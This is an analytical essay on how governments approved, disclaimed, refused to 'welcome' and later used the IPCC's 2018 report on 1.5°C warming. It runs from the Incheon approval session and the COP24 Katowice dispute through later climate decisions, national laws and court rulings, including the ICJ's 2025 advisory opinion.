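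In the IPCC's terms, the joint session of the working groups approved the summary line by line and accepted the full report. The Panel then accepted both actions in plenary, according to the formal decision in the IPCC's report of the session. Earth Negotiations Bulletin uses different terms, writing that the Panel "adopted" the summary and "approved" the underlying report. The joint session closed at 2:50 pm on Saturday, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin puts the end of the whole meeting at 3:41 pm. Between those times, three governments stated what their agreement did not mean.

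Saudi Arabia expressed its "substantial disagreement" with the references to nationally determined contributions (NDCs). Delegates in the room heard it object to NDCs in the full report and to the Paris Agreement in the summary. In its written statement, it objected to NDCs in both, even though the approved paragraph no longer used the term. The Saudi delegation argued that the Panel had agreed at the scoping stage to leave NDCs out. It attached a list of 32 places where the technical summary, the chapters and the glossary mentioned them, including a box on low-carbon pathways in the Gulf states, and said that such material should not be in the report. It warned that the Panel had to respect the mandate to keep "its members' ownership of these reports". Saudi Arabia was turning the usual ownership argument into a condition, by making its sense of ownership depend on the Panel avoiding certain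 subjects.

Egypt's written statement is much narrower than its reported opposition in the plenary. In it, Egypt records that the pledges, especially those of developing countries, depend on the conditions each country attached to them. Egypt does not object there to naming the Paris Agreement, which the statement also mentions.

The United States, which had just accepted the report and approved its summary, made the broadest statement. It said that accepting the report "does not imply endorsement by the United States of the specific findings", and that approving the summary signifies only that the summary is consistent with the factual material in the full report. It added that because governments had not agreed on the contents of the report, approving the summary should not count as American endorsement of "all of the findings and key messages".

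This is a mostly correct reading of the rules, but it omits the line-by-line agreement that approval also involves. The American delegation had agreed to the lines of the summary and had helped write several of them. The phrase "all of", which Bose's report of the statement omits, leaves open the possibility that the United States endorsed some of the findings. The statement does not specify which, so a later official could decline to stand behind any particular one.

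The United States then criticized the report itself. It said that research on 1.5°C was limited and often recent, and that modelled results for specific temperatures had inherent limitations. It also said that the authors had substantially revised parts of the report after the second draft, sometimes with new literature, without full review of the changes. These criticisms are in tension with the United States having just agreed to accept the report in the IPCC sense. The statement ended by repeating that the United States intended to leave the Paris Agreement unless it found better terms.

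The IPCC's report of the session records no such statement from China, though China had been just as willing to argue over the text. Besides its work on equity and the carbon budget, it objected to a claim that limiting warming to 1.5°C would make sustainable development "easier to achieve", because the trade-offs of cutting emissions could be large. An author defended the claim from the literature, but governments instead approved a statement that limiting warming to 1.5°C rather than 2°C would avoid more impacts. China also questioned the high confidence given to a finding that some pathways avoid bioenergy with carbon capture altogether, because the finding rested on only a few studies. The authors lowered the rating to medium. The list of participants includes 14 people in the Chinese delegation, from the meteorological administration, the science ministry and the foreign ministry's treaty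 and law department, among others. Several parts of the Chinese government therefore knew what it had agreed to.

### What the week settled

The session narrowed what governments were disputing. On Monday, Saudi Arabia questioned the credibility of the science behind the opening statement on observed warming, and the authors replied that more than 1,000 studies supported it. On Saturday, Saudi Arabia called a figure on sustainable development a "misrepresentation of the literature". Governments approved both passages, and neither complaint appears in the Saudi closing statement, which is about the Panel's mandate. Saudi Arabia did not claim there that the estimate of 52–58 billion tonnes was wrong. The United States raised doubts about confidence and review but did not reject any particular finding, so neither government denied the science in what it put on record that afternoon.

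Neither gave the summary political acceptance, however, and the United States explicitly said so before the ministers, journalists and negotiators for whom the summary was written could use it. Disclaiming the text was also easy, because no rule made a delegation choose between approving the summary and distancing itself from it. The IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, told the three governments that their statements would go into the report of the session. When the State Department repeated its position in December, it could truthfully say that it had held that position since the day the summary was approved.

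## The refusal to "welcome" the report at COP24

Two months after the Incheon meeting, governments in Katowice debated for much of an afternoon whether one paragraph should "welcome" the report. UN bodies use a small set of verbs to respond to documents, and negotiators know roughly what each one commits them to.

### Four verbs

In September 2001, the UN General Assembly adopted decision 55/488 on the weakest of these verbs. *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) "reiterates" that both are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". Presumably the Assembly repeated the point because delegations kept reading approval into the words.

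The ruling covers the Assembly's own usage, and the parties to the UNFCCC are a separate body. But climate negotiators understand the phrase in the same way. Abeysinghe, Prolo and Tenzing, in *Climate negotiations terminology*, a pocket guide for delegates from the least developed countries, define taking note of a document as recognizing that it exists, without endorsing its content. From weakest to strongest, the verbs that matter here are:

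- "Takes note of" or "notes": the body records that the document exists.
- "Notes with appreciation": the body also expresses thanks. In the guide, "appreciating" something means recognizing its value and so encouraging more of it.
- "Welcomes": the body is glad to have the document and treats it as a contribution to its own work.
- "Endorses": the body supports what the document contains.

"Welcomes" is the least precise of the four, because its force depends on what follows it. The main decision of COP24, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), uses it in both a strong and a weak sense. Governments welcomed "with appreciation" an assessment of climate finance, "in particular its key findings and recommendations" on the growth of money flowing to developing countries, which clearly approved the content. In the same decision they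 welcomed a stocktake of climate action before 2020, which expressed little more than pleasure that it had happened. A delegation can therefore refuse to welcome a report on the grounds that this would mean approving its findings, and those who want the word can reply that it commits nobody to any particular finding.

None of the four verbs creates a legal duty. Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown* gives "shall" as an example of a word with special legal status in these texts. But "note" can still seem cold. United Nations drafting guidance lists taking note of reports among routine matters, along with elections and the time and place of meetings. Small island states had fought for the 1.5°C report and did not regard it as routine.

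### Deciding without a vote

The convention leaves the COP to adopt its own rules of procedure. At the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties could not agree on the voting rule, and the rules are still a draft. The parties apply this draft at each session, except for the voting rule. UNFCCC (2025), the secretariat's guide for meeting chairs, still refers to "the draft rules of procedure being applied". Because no rule sets the majority needed to pass a decision, the parties decide by consensus, and even a very small country can block a text.

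SBSTA works in the same way. It adopts conclusions and prepares draft decisions for the COP, which has the final word. The guide describes SBSTA as a bridge between research, notably the IPCC's, and the needs of policymakers. If SBSTA cannot finish an item, draft rule 16 automatically moves it to the next session's agenda, unless the COP decides otherwise. Delegates lose any text they had prepared on it. Using the rule is ordinary, and SBSTA also invoked it on 8 December for emissions from international aviation and shipping.

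In the IPCC, a government can record its dissent without blocking the text. UNFCCC delegations can do something similar by joining a consensus and reading a statement that limits what their agreement means. The United States tried to do this in Katowice.

### Saturday, 8 December

Delegates had discussed the report during the first week under the agenda item "research and systematic observation", with facilitators from Uganda and Germany, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice*. SBSTA's chair, Paul Watkinson of France, then brought draft conclusions to the closing plenary. In the disputed paragraph, SBSTA "noted" the special report, "welcomed the efforts of the IPCC experts" and took note of gaps in knowledge related to systematic observation. REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), a post on a blog about forest carbon schemes,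 reproduces the paragraph and transcribes much of the debate.

Watkinson got through the first eight items in about half an hour. Then the Maldives, speaking for the small island states, refused to accept the paragraph. Its delegate pointed out that governments had asked for the report and that the IPCC had accepted it in October as comprehensive, objective and balanced. The delegate asked what signal it would send "if we cannot welcome the best available science". The Maldives was treating the IPCC's acceptance of the report as a reason for governments to accept it politically.

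Many others asked to "welcome" the report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists the European Union, the least developed countries, a group of Latin American countries, and another group that includes South Korea, Mexico and Switzerland. Norway, Canada, New Zealand, Argentina, Ghana, South Africa, Tanzania and Zambia took the same position. REDD-Monitor adds Nepal, Belize, Tuvalu and Bhutan.

The four objectors gave different reasons or none. The United States was ready to accept the draft as it stood. Its delegate thanked the scientists and repeated the October disclaimer that approving the summary did not imply American endorsement. In the transcript, the delegate never argues against the word "welcome", and Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists only Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia as opposing it. The United States explicitly refused only afterwards, through the State Department's spokesman. He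 also told Scientific American that the United States "has not endorsed the findings", ruling out the partial endorsement that the October statement had left possible.

Kuwait asked to keep the draft and gave no reason. Russia welcomed the authors' work but saw no "need to welcome the report" and thought noting it was enough.

Saudi Arabia spoke longest, and only about procedure. Its delegate ridiculed "a war between 'welcome' and 'note'" and complained that the small islands should have objected in the negotiating room instead of in plenary "under everyone's eyes". He then argued that the Maldives had only made a counter-proposal, not an objection, and that he would not discuss any change until somebody objected. If Watkinson had accepted this argument, he could have treated the draft as unopposed and adopted it with "noted" unchanged.

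Saint Kitts and Nevis replied that, "for the avoidance of doubt", it did object. Its delegate added, to applause, that if anything about the discussion was ludicrous, it was that the body could not welcome a report it had requested.

Watkinson warned that rule 16 would apply if nobody changed position, and suspended the meeting. Delegates huddled in front of the podium for more than an hour. When the meeting resumed, he proposed deleting the sentence that noted the report, so that the paragraph would begin by welcoming "the efforts of the IPCC experts on the report". The report's title would remain in a footnote. Under this text, SBSTA would neither note nor welcome the report itself.

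The European Union turned this down because it wanted clear language welcoming this and later IPCC reports. Colombia, speaking for the Latin American group, said it could not accept "such a weak formulation", and the Maldives and Ethiopia also rejected it. Watkinson announced that there was no consensus, applied rule 16 and said he was very disappointed.

Several delegations then welcomed the report in their own names. Four groups, along with Canada, New Zealand and Norway, asked SBSTA to record in its session report their concern about the lack of agreement. In Incheon, Saudi Arabia and Egypt had wanted their objections on record.

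### Who withheld consent

Scientific American wrote that four countries "blocked" nearly 200 others from welcoming the report. This is true, but the supporters of "welcome" also withheld consent by refusing "note", which the four would have accepted. In the published accounts, every delegation that turned down the final compromise supported the report. Carbon Brief writes that climate-vulnerable countries triggered the postponement, though it makes clear that they did so in anger at the four.

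The small islands and their allies were to blame for the impasse if the chair's draft was the default, but the four countries that refused to welcome the report were to blame if a body normally welcomes a report it asked for. The second view seems more natural, and the African Group supported it by stating that it had always welcomed the IPCC's work. But consensus procedure favours neither text, which is why the Saudi delegate tried so hard to establish the draft as the default.

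The supporters had sensible reasons to prefer no text to a weak one. The European Union worried that wording that thanked the authors but ignored their report could easily be used again the next time. Failing to agree would also do little harm, because the item would return in June and the COP still had a week to run. Saudi Arabia also lost little if SBSTA adopted nothing, so neither side had much reason to give way.

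The embarrassment that had swayed the Saudi delegation in Incheon was also weaker in Katowice, because Saudi Arabia now shared the blame with three other countries, including the United States.

### What China said

Neither account of this debate over "welcome" mentions China. Earlier in the same plenary, China praised a new platform for indigenous peoples but expressed "serious concerns" about the text that set it up. So the Chinese delegation was present and willing to complain about wording.

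China probably said nothing about the IPCC report. The official SBSTA report counts statements by 30 parties on the item, some on behalf of groups. Earth Negotiations Bulletin and REDD-Monitor name 24 speakers between them, which leaves about six unidentified. China could be one of the six, though it would be odd for both accounts to miss a Chinese statement in the most heated argument of the day.

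None of the groups that spoke on the item included China. The largest group it works with, the Group of 77 and China, could hardly have taken a position, because two of its members, the Maldives and Saudi Arabia, disagreed. South Africa, which negotiates alongside China, India and Brazil, spoke only for itself when it asked for "welcome".

China could have made a case for reservations but apparently chose not to. In Incheon it had pressed for more on equity, which the Saudis were about to use as an argument against the report. It lost little by staying out, since other countries' objections had already ensured that SBSTA would not welcome the report, and it avoided appearing in the headlines beside the United States. The published accounts do not show whether this was calculation or indifference.

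### The settlement

Ministers took over in the second week. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–15 December 2018* (2018) describes consultations under Isabella Lövin of Sweden and Carlos Manuel Rodriguez of Costa Rica on how to recognize the IPCC report. The consultations also covered the Talanoa Dialogue, a year-long exchange about collective progress on cutting emissions.

Saudi Arabia's senior negotiator, Ayman Shasly, told Hickman (2018), in *The Carbon Brief Interview*, that he had initially proposed a text in which the COP would "note" the report, "acknowledging the scientific and knowledge gaps in the report". He called this wording purely factual. "Note" is neutral on its own, but adding the report's gaps without any praise would have made the sentence more disapproving. The chair's draft had also mentioned gaps, but only those related to systematic observation, and it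 had thanked the experts.

On 15 December the COP adopted decision 1/CP.24, which has six paragraphs on the IPCC and its report. In them the parties:

- recognize the IPCC's role in providing "scientific input";
- express "appreciation and gratitude" to the IPCC and the scientific community for providing the report, "reflecting the best available science";
- welcome "the timely completion" of the report "in response to the invitation from Parties";
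- invite parties "to make use of the information contained in the report" under all relevant agenda items;
- ask SBSTA to consider the report in June 2019 "with a view to strengthening the scientific knowledge on the 1.5 °C goal";
- encourage parties to keep supporting the IPCC's work.

The supporters got the verb "welcomes" into the text, but the four objectors prevented it from applying to the report itself. Read literally, the text welcomes only the fact that the IPCC finished the report on time. Carbon Brief calls the wording "somewhat fudged".

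The words "reflecting the best available science" matter more. They echo what the Maldives had said on 8 December, and they are a judgment on the report's quality, which "welcomes" would not necessarily have been. The four objectors did not block them, and neither did China. The decision is still not political acceptance, because no government stated in it that it took the findings as a basis for policy. But a government that later called the report unscientific would now contradict a text it had joined in adopting in a political forum, whereas before Katowice it would have contradicted only its conduct in the IPCC.

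The decision does not mention Saudi Arabia's "gaps". The closest wording is the phrase about strengthening scientific knowledge. It probably helped keep the phrase in the text that a sceptic can read it as an admission that the knowledge is weak, while anyone else can read it as an ordinary request for more research.

### Bonn and Monaco, 2019

SBSTA was due to take up the report again in Bonn in June 2019. There, according to Climate Home News' *UN report on 1.5C blocked from climate talks*, Saudi Arabia disputed the science, and formal discussion of the IPCC's findings ended. Conference decisions drew on the report again from 2021 onwards. But the request to consider the report, which its supporters had won in Katowice, had given Saudi Arabia another chance to contest it.

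The dispute then returned to the IPCC. In September 2019 the Panel met in Monaco to approve the summary of a report on the oceans and the frozen parts of the Earth. The draft included the sentence "This assessment reinforces findings in IPCC Special Report on 1.5 C". According to the AFP news agency story *Oceans, climate report approved after all-night standoff* (2019), Saudi Arabia held up the summary over this reference, the talks ran through the night, and the sentence was removed. One participant told AFP that the Saudis seemed to have come only "to block any language on 1.5C".

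The Monaco episode casts more doubt on the idea that approval binds a government than the refusal in Katowice does. In Katowice, Saudi Arabia could argue that science belonged in the IPCC and that a political body did not need to endorse it. The Monaco meeting was a session of the IPCC itself, where Saudi Arabia had let the 1.5°C summary through less than a year earlier. The sentence it opposed there stated only how one assessment related to another and did not ask anyone to adopt a policy or endorse a goal. Evidently, a government can approve a text and later prevent the same body from citing it.

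### Why the four refused

The most common explanation is oil. REDD-Monitor points out that the four countries are the world's three largest oil producers and the tenth largest. Alden Meyer told Scientific American that scientific certainty is "anathema" to the Saudis "because it would impact their oil sales". *COP24*, by the British think tank ECIU, calls the refusal honest because the report threatened Saudi Arabia's national interest.

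Shasly's interview supports this reading, perhaps more than he may have intended. He was a consultant to the Saudi petroleum ministry and had worked in China for the state oil company, Saudi Aramco. He said his country depended heavily on a "single source of income" and wanted to move away from fossil fuels, but needed time, perhaps "15, 20, 30 years". A government that wants to make this change slowly has an obvious reason to dislike a report best known for its finding about how little time there is.

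But producing oil alone does not predict a country's position. Norway and Canada both export a lot of oil, yet they asked to "welcome" the report. The United States was also a major producer in 2015, when it joined the consensus to request the report. Oil explains the Saudi position well, including its persistence through Bonn and Monaco. It probably explains Kuwait's too, though Kuwait said so little that this is a guess based on its economy. For the United States and Russia, oil is at best a partial explanation.

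The United States explained its refusal as caution about endorsing the report. This has some basis, because a delegation that wants to be sure it endorses nothing is right to prefer "notes" to "welcomes".

The United States applied this legal caution selectively, however, so it explains the form of the objection better than the reluctance behind it. In decision 1/CP.24 the United States accepted language welcoming the key findings of the climate finance assessment and describing the 1.5°C report as "reflecting the best available science". If it had been worried about implying endorsement in general, both phrases should have troubled it at least as much as welcoming the 1.5°C report did. It could also have accepted "welcome" and read out its disclaimer, as it did with "note".

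The change of administration better explains the refusal. Between the request in 2015 and the report in 2018, the United States went from helping to negotiate the Paris Agreement to planning to leave it. At a Group of 20 meeting in Argentina shortly before Katowice, the United States was the only member that declined to endorse the agreement, according to Scientific American; Saudi Arabia and Russia both endorsed it. Refusing to welcome a report on the agreement's more ambitious goal fits this broader change in American climate policy. The United States still sent about 40 officials to Katowice, where the State Department's team kept working for long-standing American aims, such as strong rules on how countries report their emissions.

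A change of government can't explain the Saudi refusal. Shasly, a senior negotiator in both the IPCC and the UNFCCC, had taken part in the Paris negotiations, and by his account he had argued even then that the IPCC had no literature on 1.5°C to assess.

Shasly explained the refusal by saying that the report was incomplete. To welcome it, he told Hickman, would be "giving legitimacy" to a report with gaps in its science. He complained that it left out what the 1.5°C goal would cost developing countries and how much finance and technology they would need. He also objected that it treated the problem as one of future emissions, passed over who had caused it historically, and did not call on developed countries to make room in the remaining carbon budget for others to grow. And he thought that governments had put politics ahead of science by ordering a report on a subject that researchers had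 barely studied, so that the IPCC had to make "something out of nothing".

He also described an exchange over the figure that relates emissions cuts to the UN's development goals. When he asked why the authors had combined land and ocean in one category, they removed the ocean. He doubted the scientific value of a figure that one delegate's comment could change. But approval sessions exist so that authors can respond to such comments, and refusing to correct a category that made no sense might have looked just as unscientific.

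Some of these complaints have merit, and India and China had made similar points in Incheon. However, the complaints do not explain the refusal well.

- Many countries that shared them still supported the report. The least developed countries have at least as much reason as Saudi Arabia to worry about finance and room to develop, and they asked for "welcome".
- The Saudi delegate did not mention gaps in the plenary on 8 December. In REDD-Monitor's transcript he talks only about procedure, and the argument about science appears in a statement to reporters two days later and in the interview the day after that.
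- Saudi Arabia expressed the hope that all parties could welcome a later report once it had filled the gaps. Yet in Monaco it opposed a sentence stating that new research reinforced the earlier findings, which is the sort of progress it had said it was waiting for.

Shasly also repeated the Saudi complaint from Incheon about the late draft of the summary. Hickman reminded him that governments had already had the report for months. ECIU dismissed the complaint as "preposterous" and called the refusal a U-turn from October. A late draft is a reason to object to the summary before approving it, but a weak reason to refuse to welcome the report two months later, when everyone had had time to read the approved version.

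Russia's position is the hardest of the four to explain. It said it saw no need to welcome the report and did not elaborate. Its economy's dependence on oil and gas may be the reason, but it may also have simply preferred the weaker word and happened to agree with the other three.

### How much the verb mattered

REDD-Monitor regards the dispute as a distraction and questions whether accepting the chair's text would really have been so bad. Keeping fossil fuels in the ground was not on the agenda in Katowice, and the Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels, so REDD-Monitor argues that whichever verb the delegates chose would not have addressed the cause of the problem. Carbon Brief's account of the conference gives this argument some support. It cites research released during the first week, which projected that CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry would grow by about 2.7% in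 2018, the fastest rise in seven years.

Saint Kitts and Nevis had answered a version of this argument in the plenary. Its delegate said the underlying question was whether the convention could receive a report it had asked for, not a choice "between one word or another". Elina Bardram, a European Commission official, told Scientific American that the COP had to recognize the report and also start "genuine global reflection" about whether countries' plans were adequate. On this view, welcoming the report was a first step, and parties that could not agree to it were unlikely to go on to reassess their plans.

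How the objectors behaved is better evidence that the verb mattered. If they had thought the word empty, they would have had nothing to gain from a row in front of the press. The State Department believed it would imply endorsement, Shasly believed it would confer legitimacy, and Saudi Arabia kept resisting for most of the following year. Governments that wanted the word and governments that feared it seem to have agreed about its political value. They could all have been wrong, but such a word works partly by setting expectations, and those depend heavily on shared beliefs about the word.

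It is much harder to show that "welcome" would have changed anything outside the conference. Ronny Jumeau, a negotiator for Seychelles, complained to Scientific American that delegates were "negotiating as if the 1.5 report never came out". He was describing the whole negotiation, and it is not clear that a different verb in the conclusions on research and systematic observation would have changed that. The opposite claim, that the quarrel took time delegates needed for serious work, is also weak, because it lasted only part of one afternoon and the parties still adopted most of the rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement a week later.

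The refusal may even have helped the report by drawing attention to it. About 1,500 journalists were in Katowice, and REDD-Monitor lists five headlines about the dispute from the next two days. If SBSTA had welcomed the report in paragraph 11 of its conclusions, few of the journalists would have written about it.

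## How later negotiations, national laws and courts used the report

Three years after Katowice, governments put the report's best-known numbers into a conference decision without naming the report. In the UNFCCC's *Glasgow Climate Pact* (2021), the parties to the Paris Agreement recognized that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting global CO2 emissions "by 45 per cent by 2030 relative to the 2010 level" and reaching net zero around the middle of the century. The percentage and base year match the 2018 summary, and the IPCC had not yet replaced these figures in November 2021.

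Recognizing that 1.5°C requires a 45% cut went further than welcoming the report would have, because welcoming a report leaves open which of its findings a government accepts. The four governments that had refused to welcome the report were all parties to the Paris Agreement by then, and none of them blocked the sentence.

The parties also resolved in Glasgow to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. The finding on emissions gives the cut needed to meet that goal, so it was harder for a government that had agreed to both statements to set the finding aside. This comes close to political acceptance, though only collectively, because no country committed to a share of the 45% cut.

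The wording moved towards the approved summary during the conference. A draft of 10 November, which CNN (2021) published, referred to limiting warming to 1.5°C "by 2100". Under that wording, temperatures could have exceeded 1.5°C for decades before falling back by 2100. In the summary, the 45% cut applies to pathways that stay below 1.5°C or barely exceed it. The final text drops "by 2100" and adds deep cuts in other greenhouse gases. It still leaves out the word "about" and the summary's range of 40% to 60%, so the 45% figure looks more exact than it is.

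In the same decision, governments also explicitly welcomed the IPCC's latest report on the physical science of climate change. The word "welcome" had ended the debate in Katowice, but it caused no similar breakdown in Glasgow. The new report did not cover emissions pathways, which may have made it easier to welcome, and the United States had changed administrations again.

### Dubai and Belém

In Dubai in 2023, the parties completed the first global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. They recorded its outcome in decision 1/CMA.5, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting*. They recognized that limiting warming to 1.5°C "with no or limited overshoot" requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall 43% below their 2019 level by 2030 and 60% below it by 2035, with net zero CO2 by 2050. Compared with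 the Glasgow text, this one covers all greenhouse gases, uses a later base year, adds a figure for 2035 and restores the condition about overshoot. The percentages come from the IPCC's next assessment after the 1.5°C report, whose summary governments had also approved line by line.

Two other passages in the decision concern subjects that governments had fought over in Incheon. The parties acknowledged that they "are not yet collectively on track" to achieve the Paris Agreement's goals. A similar judgment on national pledges had nearly held up the whole summary in 2018. The parties also called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels". *Global stocktake outcome adopted over North-South divide* (Bomzan and Raman, 2023) describes this as the first such call in any decision under the UNFCCC or the Paris Agreement. No IPCC summary could have contained that call, because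 the Panel does not recommend policies. But the political body agreed to it five years after delegates had removed even a projection of falling fossil fuel investment from the scientific summary.

The main decision of the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, mentions the Panel twice. In the text printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2026), the parties recognize the centrality of equity and the best available science, "as provided by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change". In Katowice, the parties had thanked the Panel for one report that reflected the best available science, but here they treat the Panel as the source of that science.

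The other mention is in the preamble, where the parties recall that the Panel had "indicated that developed countries must reduce emissions" by 25–40% from 1990 levels by 2020, which they did not achieve. "Must" is the parties' word; the Panel had only given a range consistent with a certain concentration of greenhouse gases. That range appeared in a chapter and the technical summary of its 2007 assessment but not in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments had never agreed to it line by line in the IPCC when they quoted it 18 years later.

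The Belém preamble repeats the figures of 43% and 60% without naming their source. In Dubai they had appeared in a numbered paragraph, which carries somewhat more weight than a preamble. The parties also acknowledge that past emissions account for "at least four fifths" of the total carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The authors in Incheon had declined to supply such a figure, but the Panel's next assessment contained one. A government whose wording is rejected because the literature is missing can therefore get it accepted a few years later.

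*Overshoot*, from the Berlin foreign and security policy institute SWP, observes that many UNFCCC documents use the word "overshoot" to label the IPCC's pathways without seriously discussing what exceeding 1.5°C would involve. In Belém the parties resolved to limit "both the magnitude and the duration" of any overshoot, but they did not settle who would have to remove the extra CO2.

### From a global pathway to a national law

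The report's path into United Kingdom law is well documented. The Climate Change Act 2008 originally required an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. Ministers could change the percentage only if significant developments in scientific knowledge, or in European or international law or policy, made that appropriate. They also had to take advice from the Committee on Climate Change, an independent body set up under the Act. In April 2018 the government announced that it would seek this advice once the IPCC's report was out. It requested the advice on 15 October, a week after publication.

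The Committee recommended in May 2019 that the country reach net zero emissions of all greenhouse gases by 2050, and Parliament changed the target in June. The IPCC summary describes a path for the whole world's CO2 and sets no target for the United Kingdom, so the Committee had to judge what a rich country with large past emissions should contribute and could afford. It estimated the cost at 1–2% of GDP in 2050, the same range Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the weaker target. So falling costs were part of the case, along with the new science.

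Government approval of the summary had no formal role in this process. The Act refers to scientific knowledge, so ministers could equally have relied on an assessment that no government had approved. Experts wrote the advice that Parliament acted on, without line-by-line negotiation between governments.

The European Union's climate law commits the EU to net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, net-negative emissions afterwards, and a binding net cut of 55% by 2030 (European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, 2025). Its preamble cites the 2018 report as a strong scientific basis for action and as confirming the need to limit warming to 1.5°C. The report only compares 1.5°C with 2°C, so the conclusion that warming needs to be limited to 1.5°C was the legislators' own.

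Hermansen, Lahn and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Paris policy relevance*, studied how the report was used in the UNFCCC, the EU and Norway. They found that people used it to develop and legitimize the EU's net-zero target and the European Green Deal, the EU's wider programme for its economy and environment. In Norway, both defenders and critics of the government's climate policy used the report. Accepting a finding seems to settle less than one might expect about what policy a country should follow.

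### Why courts relied on the Panel

A court can give weight to an IPCC finding because governments approved it, because the scientific work is good, or because nobody in the case disputes it. Only the first reason depends on an approval session like the one in Incheon.

In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had sued the state, and the judges based the duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The 25% is the lower end of a range from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, so the case relied more on that assessment than on the 2018 report. The court found a high degree of international consensus behind the range, partly because governments had kept referring to it at climate conferences. The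 range was not in the assessment's summary, so line-by-line approval cannot have been the reason for this finding. The state did not contest the basic science, but it disputed how much the Netherlands had to do by 2020 and whether judges could order it.

The European Court of Human Rights came closer to treating approval as a reason to rely on IPCC reports in April 2024, when it ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women. The court said it gave the reports particular importance because the Panel's methods were rigorous, including how it chose literature, reviewed and approved reports, and corrected errors. It treated approval as one of several checks on quality and did not argue that Switzerland had bound itself by agreeing to a summary. It also noted that the governments in the case did not dispute the findings.

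The Court faulted Switzerland partly for not quantifying national limits on emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. Six years earlier, in Incheon, the American delegation had wondered whether a carbon budget was a useful approach.

In a May 2024 advisory opinion requested by a group of small island states, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea concluded that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, which states must take all necessary measures to control. The tribunal used the Panel's work as the best available science because it considered that work to reflect the scientific consensus, and it noted that no participant had challenged the authority of the reports.

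The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, followed in July 2025 with an opinion on states' duties to protect the climate. The UN's published text mentions line-by-line review of IPCC summaries once, when describing how the Panel works, and draws no legal conclusion from it. The court explains its reliance on the reports by noting that the participants "agree" they are the best available science. The United States and China both took part in the hearings. Elsewhere the court judges the reports' quality, calling them "comprehensive and authoritative restatements" of the best available science.

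The ICJ uses the reports mainly to establish facts, including that the build-up of greenhouse gases is causing significant harm to the climate system. Customary law requires states to act with due diligence to prevent such harm, and the ICJ holds that this standard becomes more demanding where "generally recognized scientific evidence" shows that serious harm is highly probable. So a scientific finding can make a state's legal duty stricter even if no climate conference has adopted it.

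When the ICJ quotes the 2018 report directly, it quotes chapter 5 rather than the summary, citing the conclusion that 1.5°C of warming is "not considered 'safe' for most nations, communities, ecosystems and sectors". The Panel had accepted that chapter, in the IPCC sense, without approving it in detail. If approval had been important to the judges, they would have had good reason to look for a sentence in the summary instead.

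### How 1.5°C became the primary goal

The ICJ concluded that 1.5°C is now the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal", although the Paris Agreement puts "well below 2°C" first and the court describes 1.5°C in the treaty as "an additional effort".

The ICJ reached this conclusion through the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account a later agreement between the parties about what it means. A conference decision can count as such an agreement if it expresses "agreement in substance" on the interpretation. The court quoted the Glasgow decision, in which the parties resolved to pursue 1.5°C, and the Dubai decision, in which they repeated that resolve and encouraged each other to submit targets aligned with 1.5°C. It held that these decisions were subsequent agreements on how to read the Paris Agreement, and that 1.5°C was "accordingly"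 the primary goal. It added only afterwards that this interpretation is consistent with the treaty's requirement that emissions cuts follow the best available science.

The conclusion depends on the two conference decisions and would follow from them even without the sentence about science. Without the decisions, there would be only a treaty that puts 2°C first and a report, complete since 2018, showing that 1.5°C would be less harmful. The report gives governments a reason to prefer 1.5°C but does not show that they agreed to it. The later conference decisions, rather than approval in the IPCC, therefore gave 1.5°C its legal status.

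The 2018 report is part of the history of the 1.5°C goal, and the Glasgow decision would probably have looked different without it. The ICJ calls 1.5°C a "scientifically based consensus target", but in its legal reasoning the word "consensus" matters more than "scientifically based", because a treaty goal depends on what the parties agreed.

The status of the goal affects national pledges. The ICJ held that pledges, taken together, must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, rejecting some governments' argument that they could put whatever they liked in them. To show what this requires, the court quoted the figures of 43% and 60% from the Dubai decision, although they had originated in the IPCC. The figures were more useful to the judges once the parties to the treaty had repeated them.

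A decision in Katowice to "welcome" the report would probably have been of little use here, because it would have shown that governments valued the report but not that they agreed on how to interpret their temperature goal. The resolve they stated in Glasgow in 2021 showed that agreement without mentioning the report. Governments worried about legal consequences would therefore have had more reason to resist the Glasgow wording than the word "welcome" in 2018.

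The ICJ's advisory opinion does not bind states, though the judges adopted it unanimously, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). The ICJ's reading is also open to dispute, because in Glasgow the parties reaffirmed the formula of "well below 2°C" right before resolving to pursue 1.5°C. In Belém, four months after the opinion, they largely repeated this wording, from which the ICJ had drawn its conclusion, but their decision neither mentions the ICJ nor calls 1.5°C the primary goal.

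### The report's influence and the influence of its approval

All this shows that the report mattered, but not how much government approval contributed. Hermansen and colleagues describe the policy relevance of IPCC work as indirect, dependent on context, and created jointly by many actors and institutions. The uses they found in the EU and Norway suggest that a report can be used in policymaking without being formally welcomed. They can't show whether this report could have been used the same way without government approval, because there was no unapproved version to compare it with.

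The report's influence is hard to isolate. The IPCC's *International cooperation*, a chapter of its later assessment of mitigation, attributes the spread of national net-zero targets partly to the Paris Agreement, which had already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. The 2018 report may have done more to set the target date at around 2050 than to introduce the idea of net zero.

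The clearest evidence that approval did not play a large role is that people readily used unapproved text. The Dutch courts took their percentage from material outside the approved summary, and the ICJ quoted a chapter. Defenders of approval could reply that governments' involvement gives the whole report standing, including the chapters. This is plausible and fits the ownership argument, but it would mean that taking part in the process matters more than agreeing on each line of the summary.

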